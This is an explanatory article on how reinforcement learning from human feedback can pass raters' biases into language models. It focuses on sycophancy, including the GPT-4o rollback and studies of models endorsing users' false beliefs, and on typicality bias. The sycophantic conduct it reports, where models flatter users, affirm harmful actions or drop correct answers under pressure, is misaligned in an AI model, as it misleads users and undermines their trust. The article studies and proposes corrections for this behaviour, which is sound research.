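# Do models trained on human preference feedback inherit their raters' blind spots and biases?

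## How preference training works, and how a rater's bias could reach the model

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are large language models, which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Later stages train it to answer questions. In one of these, called preference training, people read several answers to the same question and say which are better, and developers then tune the model on those judgements. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

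Raters, the people who compare the answers, sometimes make mistakes. A mistake that only one rater makes tends to average out over thousands of comparisons. But if nearly all raters prefer confident wording or believe the same popular falsehood, the error will be consistent across the data and won't average out. Whether the finished model picks up such errors depends on how the training works.

### From text predictor to chat model

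A base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the same family, gives only Bush's name and his dates in office.

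OpenAI published the standard recipe for preference training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still sets out the same sequence. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose with a screening test.

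1. Demonstrations. The contractors wrote good answers by hand, and the base model (GPT-3) learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Comparisons. On 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. Reward model. A second network learned to predict those choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
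4. Optimisation. On 31,000 prompts the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last step, the reward model rather than a human scores every answer, so whatever the raters know or get wrong reaches the language model through those scores.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons. This is limited evidence about blind spots, because the judges came from the same group whose judgements had trained the model, and they would not have penalised a flaw they could not see. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

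Current recipes have more stages. According to Lambert, they combine preference training with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and with stages in which a model learns from several specialist models at once. Other language models also supply many of the preference judgements. In academic results, these synthetic judgements perform about as well as human ones, though the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive asset. When a model does the judging, everything below about a rater's bias also applies to the model's bias.

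### What the reward model learns

Reward models usually rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into the probability of a choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $\succ$ means "a rater prefers it to". The score of an answer is $r(x,y)$, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over all the comparisons, which pushes the scores towards values that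 reproduce the raters' choices.

The formula can also be used to infer the reward gap from raters' choices. If raters choose $y_1$ in a share $p$ of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is $\log(p/(1-p))$. For example, if raters pick the more confident of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores that answer about 0.4 higher. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so $r$ is just the number that best predicts which answer raters choose.

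Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of contractors left out of training 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. So the reward model predicts a rater's choices about as well as another rater would, and most of what it learned carries over to new raters. This would include any biases the raters share as well as their good judgement.

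### Optimising against the score

The last step looks for a policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, that scores well without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy $\pi$ writes. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty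 is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the ideal tuned model, each answer's probability is its probability before tuning, multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

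Papers use $\beta$ in opposite senses. Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert use it for the strength of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses it for the reciprocal, so a large $\beta$ pushes the model hard towards reward. The parameter $\eta$ in *COMAL* (2024) has the same effect. From here on, $\beta$ always means the strength of the penalty, so a low $\beta$ means high optimisation pressure.

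To illustrate the effect of the exponential, suppose the starting model is sycophantic, meaning that it endorses a user's false belief, in 20% of its answers to some prompt. Suppose also that endorsing answers score 1 point higher than correcting ones, which corresponds to raters favouring endorsement 73% of the time. The tuned model then endorses the false belief in 40% of its answers with $\beta = 1$, 65% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 93% with $\beta = 0.25$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the model endorses the belief more often than the raters favoured endorsement. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

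Shapira and colleagues prove the general version. For any measurable behaviour in an answer, the change in its average level equals its covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting policy, divided by $Z(x)$. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than the answers that don't. For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting frequency $p$, the change also contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which limits the effect of training on behaviours the model almost never shows at the start.

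Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. This method rearranges the solution above so that $r$ becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels out of every comparison, then trains the policy directly on the raters' pairs. It relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and a bias in the comparisons can reach the model in the same way.

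### Noise, bias and blind spots

Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and the raters' errors are independent. The majority of five raters is then right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 98%. Independent errors like these are label noise, and adding more raters averages them out.

Now suppose that the same people share one misconception, so that they are all right on the same 70% of questions and all wrong on the other 30%. The majority is then right on 70% of questions, whether one asks five people or a thousand. In Bradley–Terry terms, noise shrinks the reward gap but leaves the better answer ahead, while a shared misconception puts the worse answer ahead on the questions it affects.

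Agreement between raters, the usual check on data quality, does not detect this. Two raters agree on 58% of questions in the noisy case and on all of them in the misconception case.

Rater errors that survive averaging are either biases or blind spots. A bias is a shared tendency to favour some feature of an answer apart from its quality, such as a confident tone. A blind spot is a class of errors that raters systematically fail to notice. A bias gives answers with the favoured feature a higher reward, so optimisation makes that feature more common. If raters overlook an error, an answer containing it earns the same reward as an otherwise identical answer without it, so training does nothing to remove the error. The error can still spread if it tends to occur alongside something raters like. Where raters hold a false belief, as in the example above, they will mark down the correct answer.

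Real rating data contain more than symmetric noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at how the same person scored identical or nearly identical items in two public datasets. One rater scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions, which looks like random noise. But in the dataset where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones, so averaging over all raters makes prompts seem less harmful than the consistent raters judged them. Leaving out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores may be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the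 filtered data, so the study doesn't show how these differences in the labels would affect a model.

### Raters under shared strain

Most research on shared error looks at what raters believe or like. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point to working conditions instead. They use "rater state" to mean a person's mood, attention and self-control while rating. Many raters work for the same few vendors under the same quotas, and some read a lot of distressing material. If strain changes people's preferences, it could do so for many raters at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained raters would come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation and postpone practical advice.

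If a fraction $f$ of comparisons comes from raters under strain, and strain moves the probability of a choice by $\delta$, the average probability moves by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a choice that was even at 0.50 becomes 0.53, and hiring more raters under the same conditions does not reduce the shift. This shift corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.12, but the optimised policy multiplies the odds by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is a factor of 3.3, which turns an even split between two answers into roughly 77 to 23. Separately, similarity among raters makes the data less informative than they look. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

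Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and an audit plan, but they have collected no data to test the hypothesis. Their values for $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, with little direct evidence about people who rank answers. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content, and testing it would require records that only the companies hold. Their planned pilot would run 200 prompts through three training stages of one small open model. It could show whether their measures of emotional style are reliable but, as they acknowledge, not whether rater state caused anything. The arithmetic is better supported than the psychology because it holds for any shift that raters share, whatever the cause.

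### Three places a bias can come from

A bias in a finished model may come from its raters or from elsewhere, and the solution for $\pi^*$ has a separate term for each of the main possible sources.

Raters influence the model through the reward $r$, while pretraining text influences it through the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because a base model learns the web's misconceptions along with its facts. Rafailov and colleagues say that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, without asserting it in half of its answers. The handwritten demonstrations also shape $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For InstructGPT, the same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers, so their habits could reach the model through both $r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

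In the idealised analysis by Shapira and colleagues, optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but cannot create one. In real training, a reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons will give high scores to some things that no rater ever liked, and a policy optimised heavily for those scores will drift towards them. Even in the idealised case, when $\beta$ is low, a few rare answers with extreme scores can move the policy in the opposite direction from what the average rewards would suggest. A bias that appears only under heavy optimisation may therefore come more from the reward model's errors than from the raters.

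### Four tests of inheritance

A model has inherited a bias if it has the bias because its raters had it. Four findings together would establish this.

1. The raters have the bias: with quality held equal, they choose the biased answer more often than chance, or they miss the error in question.
2. The reward model has it: between answers that differ only in the relevant feature, it scores the biased one higher, or gives no credit for avoiding the error.
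3. The bias grows with optimisation pressure, that is, as $\beta$ falls, as training goes on, or as one picks the highest-scoring answer from a larger and larger batch of samples.
4. The bias changes when the raters' judgements change and the training runs again, for instance with different raters, corrected labels or better tools for spotting the error.

A bias in the raters does not guarantee one in the reward model, because the reward gap follows the average of the log-odds, and a few lopsided verdicts can outweigh many mild ones. If raters prefer flattery by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten and reject it by 95 to 5 in the tenth, they favor it in most comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.11. A reward model that fits these choices will score flattery slightly lower on average.

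If a bias grows as the model is optimised harder against the reward, it more likely comes from the reward than from the base model alone, because optimisation does not push the model towards habits that the reward ignores. Blind spots are an exception, since one may stay level even when the raters are the reason it survives. Growth alone also does not show that a bias came from the raters. Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model, so it can carry over a preference from the pretraining text, which optimisation will amplify just as readily. Researchers can separate the two sources by changing the judgements and training again. This is the most expensive of the four tests because it requires new judgements and another training run.

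## Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a good first case for the four tests of inheritance because researchers have looked for it at several stages between the raters and the finished assistant.

Some of the earliest evidence came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied five assistants of the time: two versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

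### What the raters rewarded

To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's rating data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice from the labels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

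Here $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if answer A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ estimates how much the feature sways raters when the other features are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the reward written as a weighted sum of human-readable features.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although its exact rank depended on the set-up. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature moved the probability of a choice by more than about 6 points, from 50% to 56%, but at $\beta = 0.1$ optimisation would turn a preference of that size into a split of 92 to 8. GPT-4 supplied the truthfulness labels, so the control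 for truthfulness is weakest on errors that GPT-4 could not detect.

A second experiment asked people directly to choose between agreement and correction. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One answer agreed with the user, and the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts to make it as persuasive as possible. The other corrected the user and explained why. Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

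The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the answer that agreed with the user above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, though some of that margin may come from a preference for fuller answers rather than for agreement.

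So the raters had a mild bias towards agreement, and a reward model trained partly on their choices sometimes scored agreement above the truth. The third test was whether sycophancy grows with optimisation pressure, and the results were mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers adopted the user's wrong suggestions less often and repeated fewer misattributions of poems. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, misattributions and feedback slanted towards what the user hoped to hear both became more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or the handwritten demonstrations must have contributed.

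"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model with a short preface before each dialogue, in which a user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request. With this preface, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. It could evidently distinguish true answers from pleasing ones, but its ordinary scores didn't reflect that distinction enough. On the hardest misconceptions, when the Claude 2 reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

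### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

The theory that Shapira and colleagues developed helps to explain why optimisation can push sycophancy either way. To apply their covariance theorem to sycophancy, one can divide all possible answers to a prompt into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before tuning, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. The share of agreeing answers after tuning is then

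$$p^* = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose a base model agrees with some false belief 40% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. At $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to 52%. At $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to 83%. (In the paper's own convention, these are strengths 1 and 4.)

When optimisation pressure is weak, the change is approximately

$$p^* - p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\Delta$$

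where $\Delta$ is the mean reward gap, the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. In the example this gives $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.12$ at $\beta = 1$, very close to the exact figure. The direction of the change then depends only on the sign of $\Delta$. At low $\beta$ the approximation fails.

The next step is to trace $\Delta$ back to the raters. Comparing two agreeing answers with each other reveals nothing about whether raters favour agreement, and neither does comparing two corrections. Only mixed pairs do, with one answer of each kind. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic. For the Bradley–Terry model it is

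$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is a random agreeing answer and $y_0$ a random correcting one, both drawn from the starting model. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited, $B$ equals the mean reward gap $\Delta$.

Real choices fit the model only approximately, and for that case there is a lower bound:

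$$\Delta \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting the choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all those probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the correction is 0.22, so the theorem guarantees a positive reward gap only if raters favour agreement by a little more than 55 to 45.

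The statistic measures a bias towards whatever the user believes, rather than towards one side of a debate. Suppose one user writes that a minimum wage always destroys jobs, another writes that it never does, and raters favour the agreeing answer both times. A check for political slant would find none, since the two cases cancel out, but the reward model would still learn to score agreement higher. Balancing a dataset between opposing views therefore does not remove this bias.

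Developers can also apply a reward model without any further training, by sampling $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-$N$. It has an exact formula of its own:

$$\text{change in agreement} = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A(y),\, U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

$A(y)$ is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. $U(y)$ is the reward quantile, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. Only the ranking of the answers matters here, not the size of the gaps between their scores. In the example above, the best of four answers is a correction only if all four are corrections, so agreement rises from 40% to $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%. It would rise by the same amount if agreeing answers scored only 0.01 higher, but at $\beta = 1$ a gap that small would have almost no effect on the trained policy. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, so agreement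 rises more slowly.

Best-of-$N$ depends on how responses rank, while reinforcement learning depends on the size of the rewards, so a few extreme scores can push their results in opposite directions. This could explain the mixed results with the Claude 2 reward model. The two experiments also started from different models, which is another possible reason.

### Measuring the gap in reward models

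Shapira and colleagues then looked for the gap in practice. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and added pressure from the user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or questioned the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, telling the model to endorse the user's mistake in 64 and to correct it in the other 64. Publicly available reward models scored all the answers.

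Reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across several reward models and sets of questions, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. Answers that corrected the user scored higher on the remaining prompts.

They next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$N$ to the answers of an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. The theory almost guarantees this result if the gap is measured on the same distribution of answers that best-of-$N$ selects from. In the experiment, the gap was measured on a different model's answers, so the result also shows that a gap measured on one model's answers can predict how selection changes sycophancy in another's.

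A model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic across all the prompts together than the version it started from, even though most prompts had a gap in favour of correction. This can happen because the size of the change depends on the size of the gap and on $p(1-p)$. A minority of prompts can outweigh the rest if their gaps are larger or if the starting model's $p$ is closer to 1/2 on them.

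The experiment supports the second and third of the four tests. It cannot settle the first or fourth, because Shapira and colleagues scored answers with already trained reward models and did not examine the raters behind them. A positive gap may not have come from those raters. The answers were also written to specific instructions, and a reward model may score them differently from answers a model would give without those instructions.

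*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open checkpoints from five model families at different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, while every checkpoint with further training did so. Pretraining alone therefore does not explain the behaviour, but the further training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the result does not isolate the raters' influence.

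Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection names an alternative answer, most tuned models abandon answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of. This seems to conflict with the theory, which predicts that a model confident in its own knowledge has $p(1-p)$ near zero and therefore little to amplify. But $p$ is the chance of agreement once the objection is in the prompt, so both can be true if a model's confidence before the objection poorly predicts what it does afterwards.

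### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement, the developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest intervention that works. Among all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. There is exactly one such policy, and training reaches it by using the corrected reward

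$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

on prompts that contain a false belief. In the running example $\lambda$ is 0.5 at every $\beta$, because every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.5 more than every correcting one. Subtracting 0.5 brings agreement back to the original 40%. When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on $\beta$ as well.

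The penalty stops training from making the model more sycophantic, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with, which in the example still affects two answers in five. Subtracting a penalty of 1 instead of 0.5 would reduce agreement to 8% at $\beta = 0.25$. The larger penalty would also move the policy further from the one that the raters' judgements would otherwise produce, so the model may lose some of what they rightly valued.

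The formula above gives a separate penalty for each prompt, which would take too much compute at scale and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief, set so that agreement does not rise on average. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-$N$. Shapira and colleagues provide the theory for this approach, but they did not train a model with the minimal penalty or measure how much general quality it would preserve.

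The hard part is building $A$, the agreement detector, which has to decide during training whether each new answer endorses the user's belief. It could be another language model acting as judge, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. Users often imply a belief through how they frame a question, and a neutral answer is hard to distinguish from one that mildly agrees. Optimisation will also lead the policy to exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, if the detector responds mainly to phrases like "you're right", the model can learn to agree without using them.

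The detector also has to identify whether the user's belief is false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. When raters share the user's misconception, the developer has to check the belief against a source other than the raters.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters may favour agreement. A rater may consider the agreeing answer kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and think the answer is correct. If the second reason matters much, people who rate answers to their own prompts should reward agreement more than people who rate answers to a stranger's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic models, but they have not tested this. A direct test would have the prompt writers and a separate group rate the same answers,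 then train a model on each set of ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A thumbs-up button in a chat product collects the kind of feedback this conjecture is about. Hired raters compare several answers under written instructions, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up is usually reacting to a single answer to their own question, and nobody has asked them to check whether it is true.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding this kind of feedback to its training. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to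 limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and the user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

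This account attributes the sycophancy to users' clicks rather than raters' comparisons. If the primary signal relied on hired raters, their judgements were restraining sycophancy. But OpenAI does not say what the primary signal consisted of. It lists several factors in its rewards, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, without giving their sources or weights.

The episode resembles the fourth test, in which the judgements change and the behaviour changes with them. But OpenAI changed several other things at the same time, and the rollback reversed them all together. OpenAI has not published a comparison in which only the thumbs-up signal differs, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

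User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had A/B tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. Users' reactions were thus part of both the training signal and the check on the trained model, so training could reward a flaw that users enjoyed and the check could miss it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published earlier that week, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This might catch flattery that users tire of, but it would not catch answers that confirm their false beliefs and continue to please them.

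### How much agreement do people want?

If users always preferred more agreement, any training on their approval would make models steadily more sycophantic. Two large studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether users always prefer it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, for what it calls social sycophancy. The term covers any excessive affirmation of the user's actions or self-image, not just agreement with false claims. The prompts were requests for advice, descriptions of harmful actions, and posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On the forum posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

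The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure must be in percentage points, because the study's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and a caption in the technology publication The Decoder gives those differences as 38 to 55 percentage points. A relative increase of 49% would raise the human rate of 39% only to about 58%. On requests for advice, the average difference was 48 points, so the models affirmed the user in roughly 87% of cases, more than twice as often as people did.

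Cheng and colleagues based that rate only on answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice had answers that counted. The models' preference for endorsement was similar when the researchers counted in other ways.

The study also included three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised them. Those it affirmed became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again about 13% higher. In the other two experiments, participants read an answer to a stranger's dilemma while imagining that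 it was their own, which is somewhat closer to what a rater does. They also rated the affirming answers higher.

According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the critical chatbot in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments included no neutral chatbot, partly because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. They therefore show that people prefer affirmation to condemnation, but not that people would want a typical chatbot to become more agreeable than it already is.

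The second study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), tested this more directly. It gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest a sum of money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or talked to the same chatbot with an added instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic by the study's measure, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. The share was 77% with the added instruction.

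Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although this difference was only marginally significant. The effects are small, but they suggest that users do not want ever more agreement.

The ordinary chatbot also made people's choices less polarised. Among participants who decided alone, those leaning in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced that distance by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. In a separate survey, 82% of 249 researchers had expected the distance to grow. The more sycophantic version had almost no effect, so the additional sycophancy removed most of the benefit.

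Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something from the arguments and discount the flattery they have come to expect. In line with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, and answers became more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. But most of the tasks were economic decisions with little personal stake. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may do more harm when a person's identity is involved, as in politics or a quarrel with a friend.

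The two studies are compatible if, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, approval rises as a chatbot moves from condemning its user to supporting them, then levels off near the amount of support current products already give. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) complicates this explanation because it did include a neutral chatbot. The experiment assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, and those with an AI discussed personal matters with it over three weeks. People normally prefer to seek advice from friends and family rather than from an AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, largely because people felt understood. People can therefore be drawn to a sycophantic adviser over time even if they rate it no higher after a single conversation,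 which is when developers usually collect feedback for training.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some released as recently as September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the average had shown no significant trend since 2024. They think this suggests that companies have already matched the level of agreement that users like. The same pattern could appear if the models had all learned a similar habit from their pretraining text, and a survey of finished products cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

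## Preferring familiar, long and polished answers

Sycophancy concerns how an answer relates to the user's beliefs, but raters can also favour features of the text itself, such as familiar phrasing, length, bullet points or a confident tone. Some of these preferences appear in people's own choices, while others are much stronger in the reward model than in people.

### Typicality bias

Chat models vary their answers far less than base models do. A user who asks for a joke about coffee five times may get the same joke five times. Researchers call this mode collapse, and most earlier explanations blamed the training algorithm. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preference data contribute as well. Psychologists have found that people like things they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. If raters share these tendencies,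 they will favour conventional answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and add it to the reward as a separate term:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, and $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a base model assigns to the answer, which measures how typical the text is. The weight $\alpha$ is positive if raters favour typical text. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt.

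To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness score, then tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness score. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality, and at 0.65 using another base model, GLM 4.5. When two answers differ in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one is rated more helpful about 59% of the time. The estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49 when the analysis covered all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness statistically.

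This is good evidence that typicality predicts helpfulness scores, but the link may not be entirely due to bias. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more typical. The regression also doesn't control for length. Text usually becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so longer answers tend to look more typical per token, and part of typicality's estimated weight could reflect a preference for length.

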